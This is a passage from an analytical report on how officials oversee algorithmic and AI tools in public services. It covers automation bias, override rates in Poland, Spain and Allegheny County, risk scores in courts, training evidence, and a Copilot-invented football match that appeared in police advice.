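The closest comparison is with doctors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and the option of consulting advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately added errors to the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73% on average, against 85% for the others. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course on AI. The sample is small, and a doctor with a real patient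 could order another test.

The Home Office's trial of asylum summaries could not show whether officials catch errors, because specialists had removed the faulty summaries before any official saw them. A better trial would deliberately leave a few harmless-looking errors in summaries of closed cases, such as a missing detention or a wrong date, and count how many officials noticed. An official who works only from the summary cannot catch the missing detention. She would have to read the transcript too, and then the summary would no longer save much time.

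Better models won't necessarily make review easier. If a new model makes one serious error in 200 summaries instead of one in 20, applicants will usually be better off. But each official will see so few errors that she may stop expecting them, and by the formula, her review would do more harm than good if she reversed more than a tiny share of correct outputs.

### From the laboratory to the benefits office

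These experiments tested students and online workers, with stakes such as a $2 bonus, rather than caseworkers whose decisions can affect whether someone can pay the rent. Officials know the rules, recognise common mistakes in their own records and can telephone the claimant, so they may catch errors that these participants missed. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green's review of the evidence, nevertheless concludes that people's judgements about when to depart from a tool's advice are typically wrong. It cites police officers who followed incorrect advice and judges who departed from advice in harmful ways.

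Working conditions could also make officials worse than volunteers at catching errors. The students used the aid for little more than an hour, while a caseworker may see the same red banner for years. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* notes that studies have linked greater over-reliance to time pressure and complex tasks, both of which are common in benefit offices.

The artificial error rates matter just as much. Skitka's aid was wrong 12 times in 100 events, and the doctors' advice was wrong in half the cases. Researchers make errors frequent because they can't wait months for one. But frequent errors may keep participants alert, so the experiments would overstate how well people catch rare errors. Experiments can also understate people's ability if the contrived errors are subtler than those a real tool makes.

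To count errors, researchers need to know the correct answer. This is simple when participants monitor a gauge that is either in the red zone or not, but harder when they judge people. Green and Chen could check their participants' predictions only for defendants whom courts had released, since nobody can know what the others would have done if released. In a disability claim, two competent assessors may disagree, and a researcher who treats the official file as the truth will count a justified override as an error.

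For these reasons, no agency should copy a value of *c* or *o* from an experiment into its own plans, but it can measure both itself. Airports already project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice, and a benefit agency could likewise mix closed cases with known answers into a caseworker's queue. It would need both cases the tool got right and cases it got wrong, with several hundred of each to compare groups of claimants. DWP's use of control cases suggests that the idea is practical. The test would be fair to staff only if the agency ran it without warning and at their normal workload of 30 files a day.

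## Records of how officials use tools in practice

Agencies often log what a tool recommended and what the official then decided. These logs cover decisions about real defendants, families and claimants, made by officials with their normal workload. The simplest measure is the override rate, the share of recommendations that officials did not follow, but it is easy to misread.

### What an override rate shows

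Suppose Daniel and his colleagues clear 2% of the claims that the fraud model flags. That could be about the correct rate if nearly every flag were right. But at Rosa's agency four in five flags are wrong, so staff who clear 2% leave almost every error in place. A low rate alone doesn't show whether the tool is good or officials approve whatever reaches them, which critics call rubber-stamping.

A higher override rate isn't necessarily better. Staff show skill in overriding flags only if their overrides are right more often than the flags are wrong. Suppose 400 of 500 flagged claimants are honest. If staff clear 50 of the claims and a later check finds that 40 of those claimants were honest, the staff have done no better than a clerk picking 50 files at random, who would also be right about 40 of them on average.

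The agency therefore needs to know who was affected by each override and what happened to them afterwards. If staff clear a fifth of flagged office workers but hardly any flagged cleaners, the average override rate will hide the difference. The agency often can't find out what happened, because an honest claimant whom Daniel refuses may never appeal.

### Published rates from Poland and Spain

From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. The program used 24 pieces of information, some from registration and some from an interview with a counsellor. People in the third profile, whom the program placed furthest from work, could get very little help. Counsellors could change a profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to official figures published in 2015 by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish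 digital rights group. Observers attributed this to lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors, and a belief that the computer was objective.

The counsellors seem to have rubber-stamped the profiles, since a short questionnaire is unlikely to have been right about more than 99% of people. But the log may understate how often they disagreed. A counsellor who typed in the answers could record one differently and get another profile without any override appearing. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) mentions research on child welfare staff who manipulate a tool's inputs in this way. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the government should have set the rules on personal data in a statute. The ruling was not based on how often the profiles were wrong. The profiling ended in 2019.

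Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate how much danger a woman faces from a violent partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the system calculates a risk level that determines how much protection she gets. Officers may raise the level but not lower it, which is sensible because a needless patrol does much less harm than a missed threat. But the power to raise the level protects women only if officers use it, and they kept the calculated level in about 95% of cases, according to a 2022 audit by Eticas, an organisation that examines algorithms from outside.

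*The New York Times* reported in 2024 that, in a review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk. These figures don't give an error rate, because most women in the system have low ratings, so some of them would be killed even if the estimates were good, and protection may have saved some women with high ratings. In 2025 the Interior Ministry introduced VioGén 2, which removed the lowest risk level. When officers accept nearly every result, removing that level probably has more effect than reminding them that they may disagree.

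### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has the best-documented tool of this kind. When someone reports suspected neglect of a child, a call screener gathers information and recommends whether to send an investigator. The screener then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, introduced in August 2016, which uses county records to produce a score from 1 to 20. The first version estimated the risk that the agency would later remove the child from home or receive another report. A supervisor decides whether to investigate. The highest scores trigger an investigation by default, but the supervisor can cancel it by documenting a reason.

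For about the first year and a half after the tool's launch, some families got the wrong score because database queries returned zeros in place of the recorded values. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues used this fault to study errors that an ethics board would not have let them introduce deliberately. Using 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, they recalculated the score each family should have had and compared it with the score shown on screen.

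Staff noticed many of the scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those who were underrated and around 30% of the rest. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the underrated families they visited, compared with 15% of the others. Investigators in Allegheny don't see the score, so their decisions help confirm the staff's judgment.

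Staff were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases where the default was to investigate, and somewhat fewer, 57%, of those where that default was a mistake. Some of the investigations that followed a mistaken default may have been justified, since the recalculated score is only what a working model would have produced, and a family with a lower score can still need help.

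De-Arteaga and her colleagues point out that staff could hear the allegations and open the original records, which still held the correct facts, and that they had learned to make these decisions without a score. It may also have helped that screeners make a recommendation before running the tool, much as in the experiments where people decided first. But the staff who compensated for wrong scores don't seem to have discovered why the scores were wrong. The researchers think staff might have found out if the screen had shown the facts behind each score.

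Even the override rate for these defaults is uncertain. Supervisors cancelled about a third of them, based on the 66% figure, but Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) put the rate at 21% in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. They counted individual children over a longer period and used recalculated scores, whereas De-Arteaga's team counted the defaults that staff had actually seen. An agency that publishes a single override rate should say how it was counted.

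### Whether staff made the decisions fairer

Cheng and colleagues compared what Allegheny staff had done with a hypothetical policy of letting the tool decide alone, which would have meant investigating every family with a score of 15 or more. After the county supplied better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) published corrected figures in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*.

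| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that staff using the tool had a much smaller racial gap in their decisions than the tool would have had alone. The researchers also observed and interviewed 13 of the staff to find out why. One worker ignored a ten-year-old prison term and searched the records only for signs of current drug use. Black parents are more likely to have prison records, so judgements like this can narrow the gap even if no one intends it.

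However, the comparison with the tool alone makes the staff look slightly better than it should. On the corrected figures, the hypothetical policy would have investigated about 59% of these children, while the staff investigated about 47%, and a policy that investigates more families can produce a larger gap. The original analysis found the same pattern at every cut-off from 10 upwards, so the higher investigation rate is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The county had also not proposed to let the tool decide. The gap in the staff's decisions was almost the same as in their own earlier decisions.

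Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that the tool narrowed racial gaps. They studied 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, mostly of neglect. Before the tool was introduced, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. That gap then fell by 3.3 points, and the gap in removals from home within three months fell by about 1.7 points, nearly half. Most of the change came from reports with the highest scores, for which investigation was the default.

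Both results can be true, because they rest on different comparisons. Cheng's team compared staff using the tool with the tool alone, and credits staff for departing from it. The later study compared staff using the tool with staff alone, and found that the gap shrank most where the tool pushed staff towards a common rule. Staff and tool could therefore each have corrected some of the other's bias. The size of the improvement is less certain, because Stapleton and colleagues found a change of under one point over a shorter period, counting children instead of reports. Two of the later study's three authors also helped to develop the tool.

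The corrected data also reversed the finding that the tool alone was more accurate than staff. It was 4.5 points ahead in the original paper and is two points behind in the new figures. Stapleton and colleagues now decline to say which is more accurate. A decision counted as accurate if it matched later removals or repeat reports. But an investigation can itself lead to a removal, and staff told the researchers they were judging whether a child was safe, not trying to predict removals.

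### Judges who overrule risk scores

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail and made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Alex Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that the gap between Black and white defendants grew. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* attributes this to two patterns that a statewide override rate would not have shown: judges in whiter counties followed the default more often, and individual judges overrode it more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

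Virginia gave judges a score predicting the risk of reoffending when they sentenced people for certain felonies. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, but that reoffending did not reliably fall. One reason is that judges were lenient towards young defendants, who have high scores because young people reoffend more. These overrides were mistakes as predictions, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who does the same thing. Whether the overrides improved outcomes depends on whether the aim is to reduce crime or to sentence justly, and the score is relevant only to the first.

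In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied which judges make good decisions when they override an algorithm. A court learns whether a defendant would have absconded only if the judge releases him, so they relied on the largely random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom release many more people than others. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these did no better than if they had picked cases at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make better use of information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking events.

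In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues gave a judge a risk score and its recommendation in some cases but not others. They analysed about 1,900 first arrests and found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail. Following the recommendations automatically would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, because they too often called for cash bail when it wasn't needed. The trial covered only one judge, who may have been better than most.

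The two studies therefore suggest that an agency should review overrides official by official, though they don't settle whether judges in general should be able to overrule a score. The agency would need several hundred cases for each official to separate skill from luck. It should use the results for feedback first, because officials who expect a penalty for each wrong override will stop overriding.

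### A trial that measured injuries

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided the problem of judging an agency's decisions by its own later decisions. They ran a randomised trial in an American county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. For a random selection of families, the team could open a tool that gave a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would remove the child within two years. Teams did not have to look at the score or follow it, but they opened the tool in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

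The researchers then matched a sample of 4,681 children to statewide hospital records. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower where the team had access to the tool. The agency investigated the same share of families, so the gain came from choosing different ones. The teams also investigated fewer of the Black children with low scores, with no detectable rise in harm, although Black children made up only 4% of the sample.

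Surprisingly, the teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills concluded from notes of the morning discussions that the score had changed what people talked about. Staff spent less effort looking up a family's history and more on what was new in the latest report. The benefit was greatest in complicated cases. An override rate could not have shown this, because the tool made no recommendations to override.

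They also estimated that the teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. This estimate comes from modelling, because the law did not allow a trial group in which the software made the decisions. The trial took place in one county, with the support of the researcher who led the tool's development. Even so, it is better evidence than most agencies have for any tool, because its outcome measures, such as hospital admission for a broken arm, don't depend on what a social worker thought of the family.

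### Why officials go along with a tool

Override rates also depend on conditions that have little to do with the tool's quality. In Allegheny, supervisors must write down why they cancel a default investigation, but not why they let one proceed. The designers wanted this step to make people stop and think, but staff told researchers that they found it tedious and rarely knew whether anyone used what they wrote.

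Suppose Daniel has 30 flagged files today and about 24 of the flags are wrong. If each override takes ten minutes to justify, justifying them all would take him four hours, while accepting a flag takes one click. He could therefore accept most of the flags even if he believes most are wrong. The agency could remove this imbalance by asking for one line of reasons whether he accepts or overrides a flag.

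Some Allegheny staff also believed that managers had an unspoken limit on overrides, because an analytics team met monthly to discuss them. They said they sometimes approved an investigation against their own judgement so that nobody could accuse them of ignoring the tool. Albright later found that Kentucky judges granted lenient bail more often when the system explicitly recommended it, and she suggests that the recommendation shielded them from blame if a released defendant committed a violent crime. People who follow a tool to protect themselves may not trust it. Teaching them its error rate won't change what they do, but they might act differently if managers defended reasonable overrides that turned out badly.

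Caseload also affects the figures. Allegheny investigated about 45% of all reports both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because the agency was already investigating as many as it could. A supervisor may agree that a family with a fairly high score is at real risk but decline to investigate because there is nobody to send, and in the log this looks the same as disagreement with the score.

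*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2022 paper on hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions were closer to the scores than those of senior staff who had decided cases before the tool existed. The senior staff were also far more likely to call for an investigation, even at the same score, so departing from the score did not always spare families an investigation. If people learn to notice bad scores by working without the tool, an agency will lose that ability as its senior staff leave. New staff could develop it by deciding some cases with the score hidden.

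Correcting a tool also adds to officials' work. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) calls it ironic that the Allegheny tool has made decisions more complicated and left call screeners to mitigate its biases. A tool can fit more easily into existing work. In the case study behind *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), supervisors used a decision aid in their regular meetings with caseworkers to discuss what to do next for a family. The same study found that tools are much less useful when they don't account for an agency's constraints.

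### Generated text in casework

Field evidence on language models is much thinner. Moon and colleagues worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that worried it was keeping some families under supervision longer than necessary. In a research test, they ran a model on the agency's case notes to see whether it could track a family's progress towards the goals in its plan, such as a father learning to control his anger. Caseworkers were not using the model to make decisions.

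The model could pick out notes about progress or departures from the plan, which might remind a busy caseworker of something she had left undone. It failed on cases whose direction depended on a social worker's trained judgement, which were the cases practitioners most wanted help with. A tool that reliably finds the routine entries may still save time, provided nobody assumes a family is doing well because the tool has flagged nothing.

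Override rates are of little use for tools that summarize case notes. If a caseworker leaves a summary unchanged, it may be accurate, or she may not have read it. Counting edits would give a change of style the same weight as the correction of a wrong date. An agency could instead take a random sample of finished summaries, have someone compare them with the original notes, and record which errors the caseworker removed, missed or added.

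### Green's argument against oversight policies

Ben Green collected 41 policy documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws, for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Some of the policies restrict solely automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest require a meaningful human contribution. Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment when an algorithm produces a particular result, as when a judge reads a defendant's score.

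His first objection is that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. His second follows from the first. If oversight doesn't work, a rule that permits a tool as long as someone oversees it will let through tools that should be rejected on their merits. The public gets a false sense of security, and agencies and vendors can use low-ranking officials as a "moral crumple zone", shifting blame for the tool's failures onto them. The warnings that Wisconsin's judges must receive with COMPAS scores are an example, since they made a doubtful tool acceptable without improving it.

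Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages, rather than banning algorithms from government or removing officials and letting the software decide. First, an agency must justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. It may not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with a human overseer. If it plans to rely on human oversight, it must present evidence that the oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. Second, it must publish this justification, and the public must review and approve it before the agency can start using the tool.

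Some officials do catch errors. Allegheny's screeners sent investigators to families that a broken tool had scored too low, and the social workers in Grimon and Mills's trial made better choices with a score they were free to ignore. Both groups had information that the tool lacked and the authority to act on it. Green's claim about what people can do is therefore too broad. It holds for most but not all of Angelova's judges. A policy that treated every official as incapable of oversight would waste the skill of the best ones.

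Green's claim about policies fits these cases much better. Few oversight rules require the conditions that helped here. A caseworker in Poland with a formal right to change a profile was in a very different position from an experienced screener in Pittsburgh who had just spoken to the caller. The Allegheny case also supports Green, which its defenders tend to overlook. The screeners softened the effects of the faulty scores for about a year and a half but did not expose the fault. That required systematically comparing the live scores with the records, which was the institution's job.

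Green's proposal would require an agency to prove its case before any use of a tool, but good evidence about oversight comes from use in real offices. Approval should therefore come in stages. The agency could first test staff on closed cases, then ask for permission to run a limited randomised trial, as Grimon and Mills did. The tool would switch off on a set date unless the results justified keeping it. Public approval is a weaker safeguard than Green hopes when the people at risk are unpopular. Before the childcare benefits affair, the Dutch public would probably have approved a tool for catching more benefit fraud. The trial should therefore measure harm to wrongly flagged people as well as fraud prevented, with limits that the agency sets before it sees the results.

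## The skills of critical literacy and the evidence on training

An official who has the right to overrule a tool still has to know when to do so. Critical literacy involves six skills: knowing what the output measures, reading its error rates, spotting a case the tool was not built for, checking sources, recording reasons, and escalating a problem to someone who can fix it. None of them requires programming, but reading error rates takes some arithmetic that intelligent people often get wrong.

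### Ten thousand claims and 1,140 flags

Suppose a company sells a welfare agency a fraud detection tool advertised as 90% accurate. The agency has 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. The tool flags 160 of the fraudulent claims and 980 of the 9,800 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Honest | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

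The advertisement is truthful, since the tool classifies 8,980 claims correctly. But a program that never flagged anybody would classify 9,800 correctly, so overall accuracy is a poor measure when fraud is rare. A caseworker reviewing a flagged claim needs to know how often flags are right, and only 160 of the 1,140 are, or 14%. Someone who hears that the tool catches 80% of frauds may assume that a flagged claimant is 80% likely to be a fraudster, which confuses the share of frauds that the tool flags with the share of flags that are frauds.

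The flag is still useful to her. If the agency picked 1,140 claims at random, it would expect about 23 to be fraudulent, so a flagged claim is seven times as likely to be fraudulent as the average one. That is enough reason to examine the claim, but nowhere near enough to stop paying it.

She should next ask which claimants the tool gets wrong. Suppose 1,020 of the claimants have irregular hours. Twenty of them are fraudsters, and the tool flags 16 of these along with 490 of the 1,000 honest ones. Flags are right 14% of the time on average, but only about 3% of the time (16 of 506) for claimants with irregular hours, compared with about 23% (144 of 634) for everyone else.

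The caseworker should also ask which fact produced the flag, and how much a second suspicious sign would add. Suppose 60% of the flagged fraudsters have an unexplained deposit in their bank account, and so do 10% of the flagged honest claimants. Then 96 fraudsters and 98 honest people have both a flag and a deposit, so a claimant with both is still slightly more likely to be honest. If the tool already uses deposits, the caseworker may be counting the same evidence twice.

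Somebody should also ask how the agency knows that 200 claims are fraudulent. A real agency knows only about the frauds it has found, and it looks hardest at the claims the tool flags. To estimate how many frauds it misses, it would have to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims.

Before writing to a claimant whose claim has been flagged, the caseworker should look for an innocent explanation in the agency's own records. If she finds none, her letter should name the fact in dispute: "Our records show £412 from an employer who is not on your form. Please tell us what it was, by phone if you prefer. We will keep paying you while we check." It should add that a computer program picked the claim for checking and that this does not mean the claimant has done anything wrong. No claimant should receive a letter that says, "Our system has identified your claim as fraudulent. You must repay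 £1,900 within 14 days." If the agency sent that letter to everyone with a flag, it would accuse 980 honest people.

### The other skills at Daniel's desk

Rosa's score of 0.71 ranks her claim against others. It can't be a 71% chance of fraud, because her agency reviews every claim that scores 0.65 or more and only one in five of those is fraudulent. Daniel, who has to decide on a single claim, should know this. He should also know what the model learned to predict. If the analyst who prepared the old claims counted every overpayment as fraud, the score partly measures how often people make mistakes on a long form.

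Cases the tool was not built for are harder to spot because the screen looks the same as usual. It helps to ask which important fact about the person has no box on the form. Someone who recently separated may have two addresses, and a foster carer may receive allowances that look like wages. When HMRC's child benefit match flagged a family who had come home through Dublin, a caseworker in Northern Ireland could have seen the problem on the first such file without knowing anything about software.

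When Daniel checks a flag, he needs a source that doesn't depend on the data that triggered it. If the flag came from payroll data showing a second job, a payslip or a call to the employer might show whether the job is real, but another screen that copies the same data will not, however official it looks.

He should then write down a reason that a colleague could test, such as "Second job belongs to another employee with the same surname; confirmed with the employer on 3 March". A reviewer can check that reason, and an analyst can search for the same mix-up in other files. Neither can do this with a note that says only "Overridden, professional judgement".

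When six mix-ups in a week come from the same payroll company, correcting each one is not enough, and somebody with the power to suspend the rule has to act. Daniel has to notice the pattern and report it to that person, with the file numbers and a request. Colleen Taylor did roughly this at the department that ran Robodebt, but the department kept issuing debts. An agency that teaches staff to escalate problems therefore also needs a named recipient who must reply by a fixed date.

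### What managers, buyers and lawyers need to know

A manager rarely reads individual files, so she needs to know how to read totals. If each of the 1,140 flags takes half an hour to review, she needs 570 hours of staff time. If an average fraud is worth £800 and her staff find all 160, the agency saves £128,000 and the reviews look cheap. No budget includes the rent that honest claimants couldn't pay while they waited, so she has to ask for that figure herself. She should also break down the error rate by group, as in the example of irregular hours, and notice when the number of flags jumps without any change in the claimants.

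The person who buys the tool has the most influence before the agency signs the contract. She should ask whose claims the company tested it on. If a fifth of the claims in the test sample were fraudulent, 67% of the same tool's flags would have been correct. The company could truthfully quote that figure to an agency where 14% of the flags will be correct. She also needs the right to test the tool on her own agency's closed cases, and the company should promise to tell her before retraining it.

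British councils seem far from this. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and other specialists in 2025 about AI in local services, especially for children with special educational needs. Interviewees said that councils rarely consider error rates, complaints and appeals when they discuss AI tools, and that fear of falling behind drives some purchases. They also described a market with few suppliers, in which a council can ask for a change but can't count on getting it soon. Seventeen people can't represent every council, but their account explains why a council buying AI may need allies as well as knowledge. Some interviewees recommended that councils share experience, including through a pre-purchase checklist from the Local Government Association, which represents councils.

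A lawyer for the agency has to ask whether an output counts as evidence. Robodebt's averages did not prove a debt, and a more reliable program would not have changed that. A claimant's lawyer should start with the fact the flag was based on, the log of who saw it, and the error rate for people like her client, all of which are easier to use at a hearing than source code. Lawyers who use generated text have a stricter duty. In an LBC news report, *Police officers at risk of accidentally committing misconduct by using AI inappropriately*, Luck cites judicial advice from the courts service that a person must have "reviewed, verified and approved" every AI output. She also reports a warning from the head of the police watchdog that officers' misuse of AI could cause trials to collapse.

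### Summaries that invent or leave out facts

A caseworker can, at least in principle, compare a score with later outcomes. A generated summary reads just as smoothly when it is wrong, and she has to check for invented statements and omissions in different ways. She can catch invented statements by looking in the source for a passage that supports each statement in the summary. To find omissions, she has to start from the source, because the summary contains no statement to check.

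One way for an official to catch omissions in a summary is to list the facts that would decide the case before opening it, then look for each one in the transcript. In an asylum claim, these might be who threatened the applicant, when, whether she went to the police, and why she left when she did. This takes longer than reading the summary and will still miss a decisive fact that the official didn't think to list, so for a serious decision the official should read the whole transcript.

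One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described a social worker who used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to summarise an assessment and found that it had "called out something completely different". If she hadn't read the summary, the interviewee said, the person might not have received the right care plan. The account is second-hand and doesn't specify the mistake. The social worker could presumably recognise it because she knew the assessment, and a manager who saw only the summary would have been much less likely to notice it.

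Generated text can also be accurate but unhelpful. In England, children with serious enough special educational needs have their own statutory plan, and a practitioner told the researchers that parents most fear losing "the nuance of their child" as plans start to look alike. Checking for errors will not catch a paragraph that is true of the child but equally true of many others.

Staff also need to know what information they may enter into AI tools. Government guidance tells civil servants never to put personal data into public AI tools, yet interviewees reported that council staff secretly paste case notes into them. At one council, more than a thousand users a month visited ChatGPT. If staff hide their use of a tool, nobody can check its output against the source or log its mistakes.

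### A football match that never took place

Police advice in October 2025 included a false claim from Copilot. West Midlands Police were advising a safety group in Birmingham on whether supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend a match at Aston Villa. On 16 October the group decided that they should not. For a meeting on 24 October to reconsider the matter, the police supplied a paper which said that Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. The clubs did not play each other that day. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), reports that an interviewee said the match came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination".

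The invented match cannot have caused the original ban, because it first appeared eight days later. However, other material from AI had reached the group before the ban. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of parliament, found that a police letter of 10 October contained questionable claims about disorder around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam, some of which came from an AI search. The letter said, for example, that people had been thrown into the river. Dutch police told Cooke that one person had gone into a canal, a Maccabi supporter apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

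Copilot was only part of the problem. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the later paper, including a figure of 5,000 Dutch officers, although the Dutch police said they had deployed 1,200. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the committee that the figure was a "professional assumption". Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, had influenced the force's assessment.

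The skills needed were ordinary, and anyone could have looked up West Ham's fixtures for November 2023. Some of the material in the paper had not passed through the force's intelligence structure, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the match did not help prepare the paper. The officer who had spoken to the Dutch police turned his handwritten notes into an email and then disposed of them, so Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said. The safety group asked for a clearer rationale, but the Home Affairs Committee thought it should have challenged the answers, since the events in Amsterdam were on the public record.

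Guildford told the committee in December that the match came from "social media scraping". On 6 January 2026 he said it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. Six days later he wrote to correct this. The committee accepted that nobody had told him about Copilot and that he had not intentionally misled it, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". According to The JC, he retired under pressure after the Home Secretary said she no longer had confidence in his leadership.

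The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog, said that Guildford's retirement would not end its interest in the case (IOPC (2026)). In August it announced that it was investigating Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. None of these allegations is a finding, and the misconduct notices may not lead to disciplinary proceedings. The investigation at least includes the former head of the force as well as the staff member, so the lowest-ranking of the five is not facing the blame alone.

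### Competence frameworks and the word "critical"

Several organisations have tried to list what people should know about AI. The best-known academic list, in Duri Long and Brian Magerko's *What is AI Literacy?* (2020), has 17 competencies for people without a technical background. The paper defines AI literacy as the ability to evaluate AI critically, communicate and collaborate with it, and use it as a tool at home and at work. Some of the competencies would help Daniel directly, such as knowing that people choose the data a system learns from, but others would not, such as understanding how computers use sensors.

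UNESCO's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Transformation* (2022) groups civil servants' competencies into planning and design, the use and governance of data, and management and execution. These suit managers and buyers better than caseworkers. The framework is designed for carrying out a digital transformation, so it mostly covers how to do that well once a government has decided to go ahead.

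The European Commission and the OECD published a draft framework for schools in May 2025, with 22 competences in four areas: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. Pupils learn to judge whether to accept, revise or reject an output, and to decide whether a task calls for AI. Although the draft is for children, it comes closest of the three to what a caseworker needs.

The word "critical" should mean at least asking that second question, whether to use the tool at all. A person can read error rates perfectly and never ask it. In the example of 10,000 claims, asking it would mean comparing the tool with other ways to reduce fraud and error, such as a monthly text message reminding everyone to report changes in earnings. The message might prevent some of the same losses without putting 980 honest people under suspicion, but the agency would have to try it to find out.

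A pupil who decides that AI is wrong for her essay can close the program, but a caseworker can't switch off a tool that her agency requires. To be critical in practice, the caseworker needs somewhere to send her objection, and the head of the service needs to be willing to cancel a purchase. Teaching staff to ask whether a tool should exist will mostly frustrate them if nobody in the agency may answer "no".

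All three frameworks are about AI or digital technology in general, so they leave out much of what matters in a benefits office. To catch Liam's false debt, an official needed to know that income is legally assessed by the fortnight, and a lesson on neural networks would not have covered that.

### Whether training changes what people do

Training can improve the arithmetic. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer et al., 2007) describes a session in which 160 gynaecologists were asked how likely it is that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. On the figures they had, the right answer was about one in ten. Only 21% chose it at first, but 87% did after learning to turn percentages into counts of people, as in the example of 10,000 claims. An hour of this training would probably help a benefits office more than a general introduction to AI.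 But the doctors were tested on the day of the lesson, so the result is weak evidence of what they told patients months later.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes a similar point about language models. It argues that a benchmark score of 85% means little to an everyday user and that people need simple summaries of how a system is likely to perform. The recommendation is sensible, but the paper does not present it as a tested remedy.

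Few experiments measure what people do after training rather than what they know. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked more of the information behind its advice than those who hadn't. Seeing a failure seems to teach people something that a warning doesn't. However, this training reduced careless checking but didn't eliminate it, and the experiment was small.

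Raja Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic in their review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. A partial improvement, like the one an explicit lesson produced among Skitka's students, would still be worthwhile for an agency.

A little knowledge of AI may lead people to rely on it too much. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft, with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more background relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off only among people with the most. An agency that gives all its staff a one-hour course could therefore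 move them from healthy doubt to overreliance. But Horowitz and Kahn measured the knowledge people already had and did not train anyone, so the pattern might reflect other differences, such as enthusiasm for technology. The study is a reason to test a short course before rolling it out, but it does not prove that short courses do harm.

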